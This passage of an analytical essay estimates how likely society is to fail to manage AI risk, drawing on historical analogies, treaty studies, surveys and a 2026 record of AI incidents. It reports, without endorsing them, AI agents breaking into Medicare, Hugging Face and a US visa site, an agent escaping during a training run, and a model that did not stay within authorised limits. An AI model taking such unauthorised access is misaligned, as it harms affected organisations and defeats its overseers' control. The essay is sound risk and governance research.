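Vermeer provides a start by comparing four technologies on features that affect how easily governments can control them:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
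|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Depends on physical things that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe policy at the time of Asilomar. On all four features, today's most advanced AI looks most like nuclear technology, since training it takes a lot of money and huge numbers of specialised chips. But a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and in this respect AI is closer to encryption. Vermeer concludes that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. International controls like those on nuclear material might suit dangerous AI if it stays expensive, but rules closer to those on genetic engineering might be needed if it becomes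 cheap.

The United States tried to control software for decades by restricting exports of strong encryption. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but people who badly wanted it could still get it, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors. The restrictions also led engineers to build deliberately weak versions into technical standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding security holes of this kind in a radio standard that public safety agencies use.

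Vermeer defines a governance failure as a widely regretted outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. The creation of the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018, counts as one because the scientist broke Chinese regulations, but selling leaded petrol in 1930 does not, because no rule prohibited it. An analyst who used this definition to estimate P(F | H) would miss the most common problem among the eight cases, which is that for decades nobody adopted adequate rules.

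*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and lists the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private organisations play a large part in developing it, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and its progress is fast and hard to predict.

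A difference between AI and past cases matters for the base rate only if it changes how likely society is to respond well. Failure is more likely when a technology is widely used in the economy, because restrictions are more expensive, and when it is hard to detect, because agreements are harder to verify. Failure is also more likely when people disagree about the danger, and they disagreed much less about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. The role of private companies could raise or lower the chance of failure, because a government can give orders to a company more easily than to another state, but companies can also lobby against its rules.

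AI Safety Fundamentals describes another difference between AI and nuclear weapons that makes failure more likely. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, building more brings little extra advantage. AI has no obvious point at which a stronger system stops being worth having, so rivals may find it harder to agree to stop. Most of these differences raise the risk of failure, so the nuclear record is probably too optimistic as a guide to AI.

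Hatz defends the analogy anyway. She finds that researchers often use it for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as borrowing concepts to describe rivalry between states, learning which policies wouldn't work for AI, or getting people to take ambitious proposals seriously. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. It failed, but it shows that powerful governments can seriously consider such an idea. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify counting it in a base rate, which requires cases that are similar to AI.

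### Treaties that worked and treaties that didn't

Using more cases leaves less room to choose convenient ones. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that gave enough detail. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with their colleague Mathieu Poirier.

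Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking them will have few consequences.

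Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to make treaties work better was a way to punish countries, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Rules about complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. Smaller negotiations also seemed to work better, and Nautilus quotes Poirier's figure of fewer than about five countries. Effects were larger when researchers measured them soon after signing, which suggests the negotiations themselves may change behaviour more than the legal obligations do.

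An AI safety treaty would probably resemble the security and environmental treaties more than a trade agreement, so these results are discouraging. A deal between the United States and China would at least involve only two countries. Enforcement might help less than the results suggest, because countries may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, adding penalties to a treaty that they plan to ignore would just stop them from signing it.

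We can't get a failure rate for Laplace's rule from the review. Five of the six policy areas showed no clear benefit on average, but individual treaties in those areas may still have worked. The average for environmental treaties, for example, can include one as successful as the Montreal Protocol. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and they are unrepresentative because researchers chose treaties that they found interesting and could measure. And a country can manage a danger through its own laws even if the treaty on it achieves nothing.

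### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of cases in which people ignored warnings about health and the environment. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* describes the 14 case studies in the first volume, from 2001, as examples of costly inaction and unheeded warnings. The editors were looking for failures, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often failure happens, even though Laplace's rule would turn 14 failures in 14 cases into a 94% chance that society fails next time.

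The agency's list also shows that people can grade the same history differently. It includes not only asbestos but also the ozone layer, which counts as managed under both rules above. The agency focused on the 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, which is long enough for a chemical that stays in the atmosphere for decades to do a lot of damage.

The volumes are more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. According to the preface to the first volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trustworthy information. If the same is true of AI, better research on its risks may do less to prevent failure than researchers hope.

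The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume, collects 88 examples that critics had described as needless regulation and compares each with reviews by scientific bodies. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that it didn't exist.

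Only four cases passed: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real dangers. For example, a US government research programme found that acid rain had damaged mountain forests, though critics had dismissed the danger. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still inconclusive. Most of the rest were alarms that had never led to regulation, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, or cases that involved a different real risk.

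Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the figure of four out of 88 makes them look rarer than they are. About a third of the 88 cases (29) were real dangers, another 29 or so were still open, and four were false alarms. False alarms would make up 6% of these 62 cases if every open case turned out to be dangerous, and 53% if every one turned out to be harmless. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that the definition excludes every case in which no one took preventive action. A scare that led companies to abandon a safe product without any new rule would therefore not count either.

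False alarms matter more for P(H), the probability that the hazard arises, than for P(F | H). A sceptic about AI risk can cite them as evidence that frightening warnings are sometimes wrong, but they don't show how governments behave when a warning is right. They do help explain why governments hesitate, since acting on a false alarm can do harm. The 1976 swine flu programme led to some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

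### Technologies that people chose not to develop

A list of disasters leaves out the cases where societies avoided a danger by not building the technology. Paul Scharre compares attempts to ban weapons in his book *Army of None*, which AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers and weapons that modify the environment before armies relied on them. Scharre argues that banning a weapon early can be easier because nobody yet knows how useful it would be, but also harder because nobody has yet seen how terrible it is.

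Complete bans have tended to work better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon. In the Second World War, European armies did not use poison gas against one another on the battlefield, but Britain and Germany abandoned their mutual restraint on bombing civilians. Both sides could easily recognise a rule of "no gas", but agreeing on which bombing raids were acceptable was much harder. Fear of retaliation mattered more than the law did. Japan, for example, used gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

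If this pattern holds for AI, a ban on one clearly defined kind of system would have a better chance than a rule that allows powerful systems as long as companies use them responsibly. But some of the banned weapons may have been easy to give up because they had little military value. Few people expect advanced AI to have little value, so successes like the ban on blinding lasers should get a low weight.

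Scientists have also tried to hold back a technology by keeping it secret. Hatz describes Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged other physicists to keep their nuclear fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Grace found that he had at best limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later got through the much stricter security of the American bomb project.

### Which way the record is biased

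People remember disasters better than successes. Asbestos left victims and lawsuits, but few people can name a dangerous chemical that a regulator stopped before it went on sale. This makes society look worse at managing danger than it is. Suppose the eight cases include every relevant failure under the strict rule but only half of the successes. Adding the three missing successes would lower the strict estimate from 60% to (5 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 46%.

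A similar bias arises when society reacts early and nobody can tell afterwards whether the danger was real. An analyst may then classify a case such as recombinant DNA as a false alarm and leave it out, because precautions that work well leave little evidence that they were needed. Leaving out recombinant DNA for this reason would raise the strict estimate to 67%, which would be a mistake if the danger had been serious.

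Leaving out warnings that proved false is correct when estimating P(F | H), which assumes a real hazard. But it leads to an overestimate of how often warnings end in disaster, because most of the warnings that weren't followed by disaster are missing from the count.

Two biases make the record look too reassuring. First, societies may now be failing to manage dangers that nobody has noticed, and no list can include these. Second, no one would be around to record a danger that had ended civilisation. Suppose society fails to manage 60% of a certain kind of hazard, and a quarter of those failures destroy civilisation. If 100 such hazards each occurred in a separate world, 15 worlds would end. Historians in the other 85 would record 45 failures, or 53%, none of which destroyed civilisation.

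This effect on P(F | H) is small for the eight cases, because only nuclear weapons among them could plausibly have destroyed civilisation by now. The effect on P(C | H and F), the chance that failure leads to catastrophe, is much more serious if catastrophe means extinction. Every historian will find that no past failure has caused human extinction, whether the true chance was one in a million or one in four. Humanity's survival of all its earlier mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it will survive the next one.

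Nobody has measured these biases well enough to correct for them. Forgotten successes probably matter most for P(F | H), because the eight cases are all famous and regulators deal with many minor dangers that never become famous. But minor dangers are also easier to manage and less like AI, so adding a hundred of them would lower the failure rate without improving the estimate.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

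Narayanan and Kapoor would object to estimating a base rate from past cases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reject several attempts to find past events comparable to extinction through AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative lessons but deny that it can justify a numerical probability.

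Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher, is more optimistic about broad reference classes. He argues that even events that seemed to come without warning, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union or the Arab Spring, belong to classes that forecasters can learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction through AI has far less precedent than those events did.

The objection is weaker against a base rate for P(F | H), because institutions have responded to many earlier warnings. But treating the 60% as the probability of extinction would be the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

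Part of the disagreement remains, because they also include governance among the unknowns that make AI risk hard to model. Institutions might behave differently from before if AI progressed much faster than any earlier danger, or if governments came to depend on AI systems for advice about regulating AI. The estimate also depends on which of the eight cases are used as the reference class. AI resembles ozone, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and aviation in that relatively few organisations controlled the technology, at least at first. On the strict rule, one of these four cases failed, which gives 33%. AI also resembles climate, tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol in that profitable companies have a reason to resist regulation. All four of these cases failed, which gives 83%.

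Tetlock's approach would be to consider both groups and adjust from there. Weighting them equally gives 58%, close to the 60% for all eight, but this agreement isn't evidence that the figure is right, since both calculations use the same cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that before a government restricts people, it needs to be able to justify its estimate to those who doubt it. A base rate can partly meet that requirement, because a sceptic can see every case and change any coding they dispute. But preferring the first group of four to the second requires a judgement about what AI is like, and the historical record isn't enough to settle that.

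## The record of AI governance so far

The historical cases don't settle which earlier danger AI most resembles. Studying the response to AI itself avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on an analogy. By December 2026 there was some response to study. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into real organisations' systems, and companies and governments had reacted in ways that an observer can date and compare.

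### From incident to response

Two incidents at OpenAI have the best-documented timelines. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age) follows the case through almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters) reconstructs that break-in, partly from unnamed sources. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report but didn't identify them.

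In this table, the days in brackets count from the start of each incident.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Public found out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 24 September (97 days) | Portal taken offline on 15 September (88 days) |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 18–19 July (7–8 days) | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) | OpenAI announced a training pause on 18 August (38 days) |
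| US visa website (Anthropic) | May to August | Unclear | October | US officials told Anthropic to help repair affected systems |
| Escape during a training run (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes | Within a week | OpenAI paused training the same day |

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, until OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing the Australian agency responsible, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining about OpenAI's delay. He also wanted to know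 why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI later apologised and agreed to send an executive to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and called the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission around late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue, and the break-in began two weeks later. OpenAI took more than seven weeks to grasp the problem after the late May sighting, rather than the one week measured from the start of the break-in.

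OpenAI reacted faster in September. California's attorney general says in a lawsuit that the company detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* stresses that no court has tested these claims.

Other companies had similar problems. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) covers three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth in September. The visa case in the table came to light a month later. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during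 testing.

### Which measures bind anyone

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | No, OpenAI can reverse them |
| Anthropic's pause of some testing and training | No, for the same reason |
| White House accord with six companies | No |
| US framework for testing models before release | No |
| US–China dialogue on AI | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 |
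| EU duties for high-risk uses | Not until December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's yearly independent audits | From 2028 |
| Federal bills that would let officials block a model | No, Congress hasn't passed them |

OpenAI and Anthropic made real sacrifices for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models a second time, for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits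 in internal tests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some work six months later, but the new policy exempts close races, where the pledge was supposed to matter most.

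The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Six companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text fits on one page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

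The US government has been more forceful than its voluntary policy suggests. Its June directive on two Anthropic models was binding, and *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that officials were dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that a government can restrict frontier AI within weeks. But outsiders can't tell what standard the US government applies. By September it still hadn't published the testing framework it had finalised in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials who act at their own discretion can also stop without repealing anything.

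State laws are harder to abandon. California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's summary in *United States*. New York's adds deadlines of 72 or 24 hours for incident reports, depending on the case, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce AI rules, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A 72-hour limit could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited before contacting Australia, if the breach had counted as a critical incident and the report had reached the Australians. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

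These state laws do more than the warning labels that the strict rule for historical cases excluded, but they work mostly through disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under these requirements, a company that has filed the right documents can still release a dangerous model. An analyst applying the strict rule would probably conclude that no US law has yet stopped the clock for AI, three years after governments began seriously discussing regulation.

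California's lawsuit might achieve more than its AI law has so far. The claims IBTimes UK describes rest on general public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The state wants a court order against OpenAI and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the court order could be much more expensive to obey.

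The EU can now enforce its rules for the makers of general-purpose models, which makes them the most direct binding control on frontier developers outside the United States. It has also postponed the duties it imposes on high-risk uses, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so the delay affects the risk of discrimination more than the risk of catastrophe.

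China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement doesn't require either country to restrict anything. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and the two rivals are unlikely to negotiate limits if they never talk.

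Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would give the commerce secretary the power to order an emergency halt almost immediately after it passed. Most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be late 2028 if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027.

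Voters seem to want action on AI. In an exit poll quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote in November, although some may have been thinking about electricity bills. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

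### Reliance on the companies' own disclosure

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies involved. California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by mid-November but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, public reports covered at most about a third of them. Not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the alarm of 27 June, the event that a reader interested in management failure would most want independently examined. OpenAI did disclose the alarm in its own report.

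METR and Redwood later found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organisation had verified this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so the public had no chance to object for the first three weeks.

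California deliberately accepted some of this dependence in SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that governments may entrench bad policy if they adopt rules too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait too long. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check the claims. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it fails if those bodies never check the claims well enough to justify relying on them.

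### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule turns evidence like this into a change in probability. In its odds form:

odds of failure after the evidence = odds of failure before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if society will fail to manage AI risk, divided by its probability if society will succeed. Someone who starts with a 40% probability of failure has odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

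- If the evidence is twice as likely in a world that fails, the odds become 1.33, and the probability is 1.33 / 2.33 = 57%.
- If it is half as likely in a world that fails, the odds become 0.33, and the probability is 0.33 / 1.33 = 25%.

Even evidence four times as likely in a world that fails raises 40% only to 73%.

Most of the measures in the table should have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. For example, the White House accord was a voluntary step. Society began with voluntary steps in handling some dangers well, such as recombinant DNA, but companies also used them to delay binding rules, as with tobacco. An observer should therefore expect something like the accord whether or not society manages AI risk, so its existence is weak evidence either way.

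Analysts can easily count related evidence several times. Suppose an analyst assigns a likelihood ratio of 2 to each of three facts: the accord is voluntary, the testing framework is voluntary, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Multiplying the odds by all three ratios raises a 40% estimate to 84%. But one cause, the administration's dislike of binding rules, could explain most of this evidence. If it explains all of it, the analyst should multiply by 2 only once, which gives 57%.

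### Disagreement about the pauses

Observers disagree most about what the pauses at OpenAI mean. Optimists credit the company with finding a serious problem and giving up training time to fix it, while pessimists say it ignored an alarm in June, acted only after someone else had suffered harm, and resumed training 11 days after its second pause began.

Part of this disagreement comes from including different events in the evidence. Suppose a break-in after missed warnings has a 60% chance of happening in a world that fails and a 30% chance in one that manages. Suppose also that, once it has happened, the company pauses with a probability of 40% in the first world and 80% in the second. These numbers are invented, but they give very different results depending on what each person counts:

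| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Probability of failure, from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the break-in | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 57% |
| Only the pause | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 25% |
| Both | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 40% |

The optimist and the pessimist could agree on every number here and still give different estimates, 25% for the optimist and 57% for the pessimist. Each should add both the break-in and the pause to their estimate, or only the pause if the estimate already accounts for the break-in.

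People still disagree about how likely a careless company would be to pause. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and within weeks it was facing investigators. Pausing may have been good for business whether or not the company had learned anything. If the chance of a pause in a world that fails is 70% instead of 40%, the combined ratio rises to 1.75 and the probability of failure rises to 54%. A long pause that let a competitor get ahead would be harder to explain by self-interest, so its ratio should be further from 1.

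### Limits of a short record

The harm so far has been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records in Australia, and Hugging Face reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets. P(F | H) concerns systems that could cause a catastrophe. Governments might respond much more strongly to those systems, in which case an estimate based on the present record would be too pessimistic. But the first serious incident might also do irreversible damage before anyone could respond, in which case quick reactions to small incidents would be falsely reassuring.

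Reported incidents can rise because companies look harder for them, so a rising count doesn't prove that AI is becoming less safe. If agents misbehave ten times a month and companies notice a fifth of the cases, they can report two. If they then notice three fifths, they can report six, even though the agents misbehave no more often. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity because it reviewed its records after July. New York's reporting rules should push the count up again in 2027, which would suggest the law was working.

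The lags in the table don't show whether incidents are becoming public faster, because the known recent incidents are those that companies discovered and disclosed quickly. The September escape became public within a week and the Medicare breach after 97 days, but an incident with a 97-day lag that happened after late August would still have been secret in early December. A fair comparison between June and September will be possible only in 2027, once the slower cases have had time to appear.

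### More telling observations

The accord's first deadline will soon provide a small test. Hiring an auditor is easy, so the companies might have a 95% chance of doing it on time in a world that manages AI and an 85% chance in one that fails. On these assumptions, meeting the deadline would lower a 40% probability of failure only to 37%, but missing it would raise the probability to 67%. Missing an easy deadline is therefore much stronger evidence than meeting one. The auditors' findings would be more informative than their appointment, especially if a company published a bad one.

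Trump's task force on AI is due to report around the beginning of February, and its head has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting. A recommendation is easy to make, so a rule with penalties that covered incidents inside the companies as well as attacks on outsiders would be better evidence that the government meant to stop depending on what companies choose to disclose.

Stronger evidence would have to involve a sacrifice that someone didn't want to make. For example, a government could delay a model that its developer considered safe, under a published standard and before the model had hurt anyone. That would be stronger evidence than a single restriction on a first release, which the forecasting panel gave even odds of happening by 2030. A company could also hold back a model while a rival released a similar one. Under its new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause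 in that situation.

The clearest evidence for a more pessimistic estimate would be a repeat of what happened in June, with staff noticing, understanding and overruling another alarm at a company that had already promised to do better. One such case would justify a larger change to the estimate than ten more incidents that nobody could have foreseen.

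## Putting surveys and history on one scale

A researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is compatible with a historical base rate of 60% for management failure. We can convert one into the other using P(C) = P(H) × P(F | H) × P(C | H and F), but only if we assume values for P(H) and P(C | H and F).

### The chance of failure behind an estimate of catastrophe

Rearranging the identity gives

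P(F | H) = P(C) / (P(H) × P(C | H and F))

The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave 10% for P(C). Suppose the hazard has a 50% chance of arising, and that failing to manage it would lead to catastrophe half the time. The implied chance of management failure is then 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 40%. The same assumptions give these results for other medians:

| Who | Event | Chance of catastrophe | Implied chance of failure |
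|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 40% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% | 20% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% | 1.5% |

The eight historical cases gave 20% under the lenient rule and 60% under the strict one. Both researcher medians are within that range, while the superforecasters' figure is far below it.

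Part of the gap comes from using the same two assumed probabilities for different events. The hazard is less likely to arise by 2100 than to arise at all, and a failure is less likely to kill nearly everyone than to cause either extinction or disempowerment. Lowering the two probabilities to 40% and 25% for the tournament raises the superforecasters' implied chance of failure to 3.8%, still far below 20%.

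The conversion also leaves out catastrophes that happen despite good management. If good management leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of failure f has to satisfy

0.10 = 0.5 × (0.5 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f))

which gives 33% instead of 40%. The 2023 median then implies 11% instead of 20%. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% can't make this assumption at all, because even perfect management would leave a 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% chance of catastrophe.

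### What each side has to believe

Someone who trusts both an expert estimate and the historical record has to give up one of the assumptions. Keeping the chance of the hazard at 50%, this table shows how often failure would have to end in catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe | If society fails 20% of the time | If society fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% |
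| 0.38% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

A superforecaster can therefore accept the historical base rate if they believe that at least 96% of failures would not cause extinction. That belief is reasonable because none of the eight dangers has come close to killing everyone, although survivors would see such a record whatever the true risk had been. A researcher who gives 10% and accepts the lenient base rate must think either that every failure would be catastrophic or that the probability of the hazard is above 50%.

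The other way to defend a very low estimate is to reject the historical record and expect governments to handle AI much better than they handled tobacco or leaded petrol. Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive can't explain most of the gap, because the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. If we treat AGI as the hazard and assume that half of all failures end in extinction, that 1% implies a 2% chance of failure.

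People's estimates can also end up far apart without strong disagreement about any one factor. The researchers' 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a threefold difference on each of the three factors is enough to produce that gap. Multiplying 60%, 50% and 33% gives 9.9%, while multiplying 20%, 17% and 11% gives 0.37%.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

For the 10% median, changing the two assumed factors gives these chances of failure:

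| Chance that the hazard arises | Failure is catastrophic 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Impossible (160%) | 80% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| 75% | 53% | 27% | 18% |

Almost any view of government is therefore compatible with the researchers' median. The values in the corners of the table somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because they apply only if both assumptions are wrong in the same direction.

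The central assumptions can't fit everyone in the survey. For the 26% of respondents who gave at least a 25% chance of catastrophe, the implied chance of failure is 100% or more. These people must think that the chance of the hazard is above 50%, or that failure is more dangerous than in the example.

Using a median causes another problem. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, warn that combining a group's median answers to two questions can give a very different result from the group's median answer to the combined question. Suppose one researcher gives the hazard a 10% chance of arising and a 90% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. A second answers 50% to both questions, and a third answers 90% and 10%. Multiplying the medians gives 25%, but the researchers' own overall estimates are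 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Similarly, the 40% in the worked example is the estimate of an imaginary person who holds the median view and both assumptions, and it may not be the estimate of any actual respondent.

Agreeing on a formula doesn't guarantee similar answers either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic. Both came from multiplying the same kinds of probabilities, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

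### How each source is likely to err

Each kind of evidence measures something slightly different and has its own biases. In this table, "up" means the source probably makes the danger or the chance of failure look too high, and "down" means too low.

| Source | What it measures | Main biases and their likely direction | What would help correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Non-response (probably slightly up); underestimating AI progress (down) | Higher payments for a random subsample; a separate question about what governments will do |
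| Forecasting tournaments and panels | Chance of precisely defined events | Underestimating AI progress (down); forecasters drawn to the field by worry about AI (up) | Tests on many unlikely short-run events; more questions about government action |
| The 2026 Delphi study | Chance of catastrophe with and without extra mitigation | Specialists rating their own risks and a loose threshold (up) | A wider panel, a stricter threshold and a forecast of how likely mitigation is |
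| Step-by-step estimates | Chance of each stage on one path to catastrophe | Too many steps and missing paths (down); an author surrounded by worried people (up) | Giving different groups different numbers of steps |
| Historical cases | How often society failed to manage a danger | Forgotten successes (up); dangers nobody has noticed (down); the definition of failure (either way) | Fixing the rules first, then sampling cases from a complete list |
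| AI governance so far | How companies and governments react to small incidents | Dependence on company disclosure and low stakes (either way) | Independent audits and a longer record |

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that forecasters are disproportionately people worried about AI, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and someone who already fears AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but the superforecasters' very low median suggests that the effect in the 2022 tournament was small.

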